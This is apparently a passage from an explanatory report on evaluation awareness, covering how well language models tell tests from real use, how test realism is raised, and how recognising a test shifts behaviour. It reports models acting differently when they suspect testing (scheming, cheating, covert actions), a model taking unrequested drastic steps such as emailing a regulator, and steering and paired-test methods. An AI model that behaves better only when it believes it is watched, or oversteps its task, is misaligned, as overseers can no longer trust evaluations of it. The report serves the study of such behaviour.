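| DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |

Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The most recent models tested date from March 2026, so today's may well do better.

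The order of the top three models is uncertain. Every model that Li and colleagues checked rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those written by other models, so a score depends on which model wrote the real transcripts. Correcting for this raised the scores of six leading models by 0.03 to 0.07, more than the gaps between the top three.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two work-like benchmarks. It classed almost none of them as tests when asked whether the motive was to complete a practical task or to measure a model, but at least 89% when asked where the transcripts came from.

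The replayed agent runs also lacked working tools. Past tool calls appeared in the conversation, but the model received no tool definitions and couldn't make new calls. This could lower the scores by making real work look artificial, or raise them if the missing tools help distinguish one group of transcripts from the other. For the refund agent, losing access to the payment service halfway through a refund would be an obvious clue that it was being tested.

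Li and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. They don't measure whether it would act on what it noticed.

### Does recognition change what the agent does?

Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate how much GPT-5.2's awareness influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average influence of metagaming was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the cheating tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings come from a model reading another model's reasoning, and they don't show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

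Another approach is to make the tests more realistic and see whether behaviour gets worse. In a technique that Ahlqvist and colleagues call critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises each of the auditor's messages and simulated tool replies, and the auditor rewrites them. With 11 rounds of criticism per message, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 changed as follows:

| Tested model | Stated awareness | Concerning behaviour |
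|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 (could be chance) |

The rewriting also changed the scenarios, so awareness may not have been what held back the bad behaviour. In the original audits, the harmful request was often explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. In the rewritten ones, the harm was hidden in routine work or introduced slowly, which might have fooled the model even if it had never suspected a test.

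In the main experiment, which used a shorter version of the technique, concerning behaviour rose in three models but fell in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and it no longer took them in the more realistic audits. Kissane and colleagues found that making their audits more realistic didn't clearly change how often the model cheated. They suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test.

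Better causal evidence comes from experiments that keep the scenario the same and change the model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited a model's reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, which changed how often it took covert actions. Other researchers use steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' awareness of being tested, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Li and colleagues cite similar steering results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

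Steering also has a weakness, because the adjustment might directly change a model's willingness to refuse, not only its belief that it is being tested. Still, the combined evidence suggests that this awareness sometimes affects behavior. The size of the effect probably varies with the model and the failure, and there is no general correction factor that the refund shop could apply to its 4%.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

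### What the remedies leave unsolved

Starting from real conversations is the best-supported remedy, but existing recordings can't include a payment error that first appears next month. The shop can come close by replaying a recorded refund up to the first payment call and returning the new error there. Everything the agent has read until then is real. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a similar method, LURE, which adds a test prompt to the end of a real agent's run and approaches the realism of genuine conversations.

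The shop still has to guess the error's wording and everything that follows. If the real error arrives during an outage, along with many complaints, the recorded conversation will show no sign of either. The old agent's style may also make a replay look different from the new agent's own work. Li and colleagues used another model to regenerate up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original writer still influenced the detection scores.

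More realistic surroundings and tool replies improve the part of a test that follows the recording. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested a version of critique refinement that drafts four candidates for each of the auditor's messages or tool replies and improves each candidate twice. It raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. They also tested Dish, the add-on that runs the model inside its real software. In coding audits, it raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, but it did not reduce the models' stated awareness of being tested.

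Making a test more realistic can also remove the rare event. Critique refinement moved the audits away from their intended scenarios, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. GPT-5.5 took the audit's purpose into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A model asked to make an unprecedented payment error more believable might turn it into a familiar one. The shop should therefore keep the error unchanged and let the model rewrite only the material around it.

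**Paired tests.** The shop can also measure the effect of recognition directly, by running two versions of a test that differ only in how artificial they look. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines the resulting "safety validity gap" as

**gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|**

where S is a safety measure, such as the rate of double payments, and c₁ and c₂ are the two versions. The study also uses harmless prompts as a control, for which the gap should be close to zero.

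For the refund agent, one version might use ordinary customer details and the other a customer called "Test User 1". If 2,000 forced timeouts in each version produced 80 double payments with the ordinary details and 16 with "Test User 1", the gap would be 3.2 percentage points. The shop should record which version did worse, since the formula drops the sign. It should also try several pairs, because changing the wording can alter an agent's choices for reasons unrelated to testing.

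A gap of zero may mean that the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, or that it recognised both versions as tests. For a timeout, the shop can compare the more natural version with real cases. An error that has never occurred has no real cases, so the comparison has to wait until the error appears in real use. If it then occurs as often as the old timeout, the shop will have about 50 real cases after a month, enough to expose an agent that pays twice in 20% of them but not to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 0.8%.
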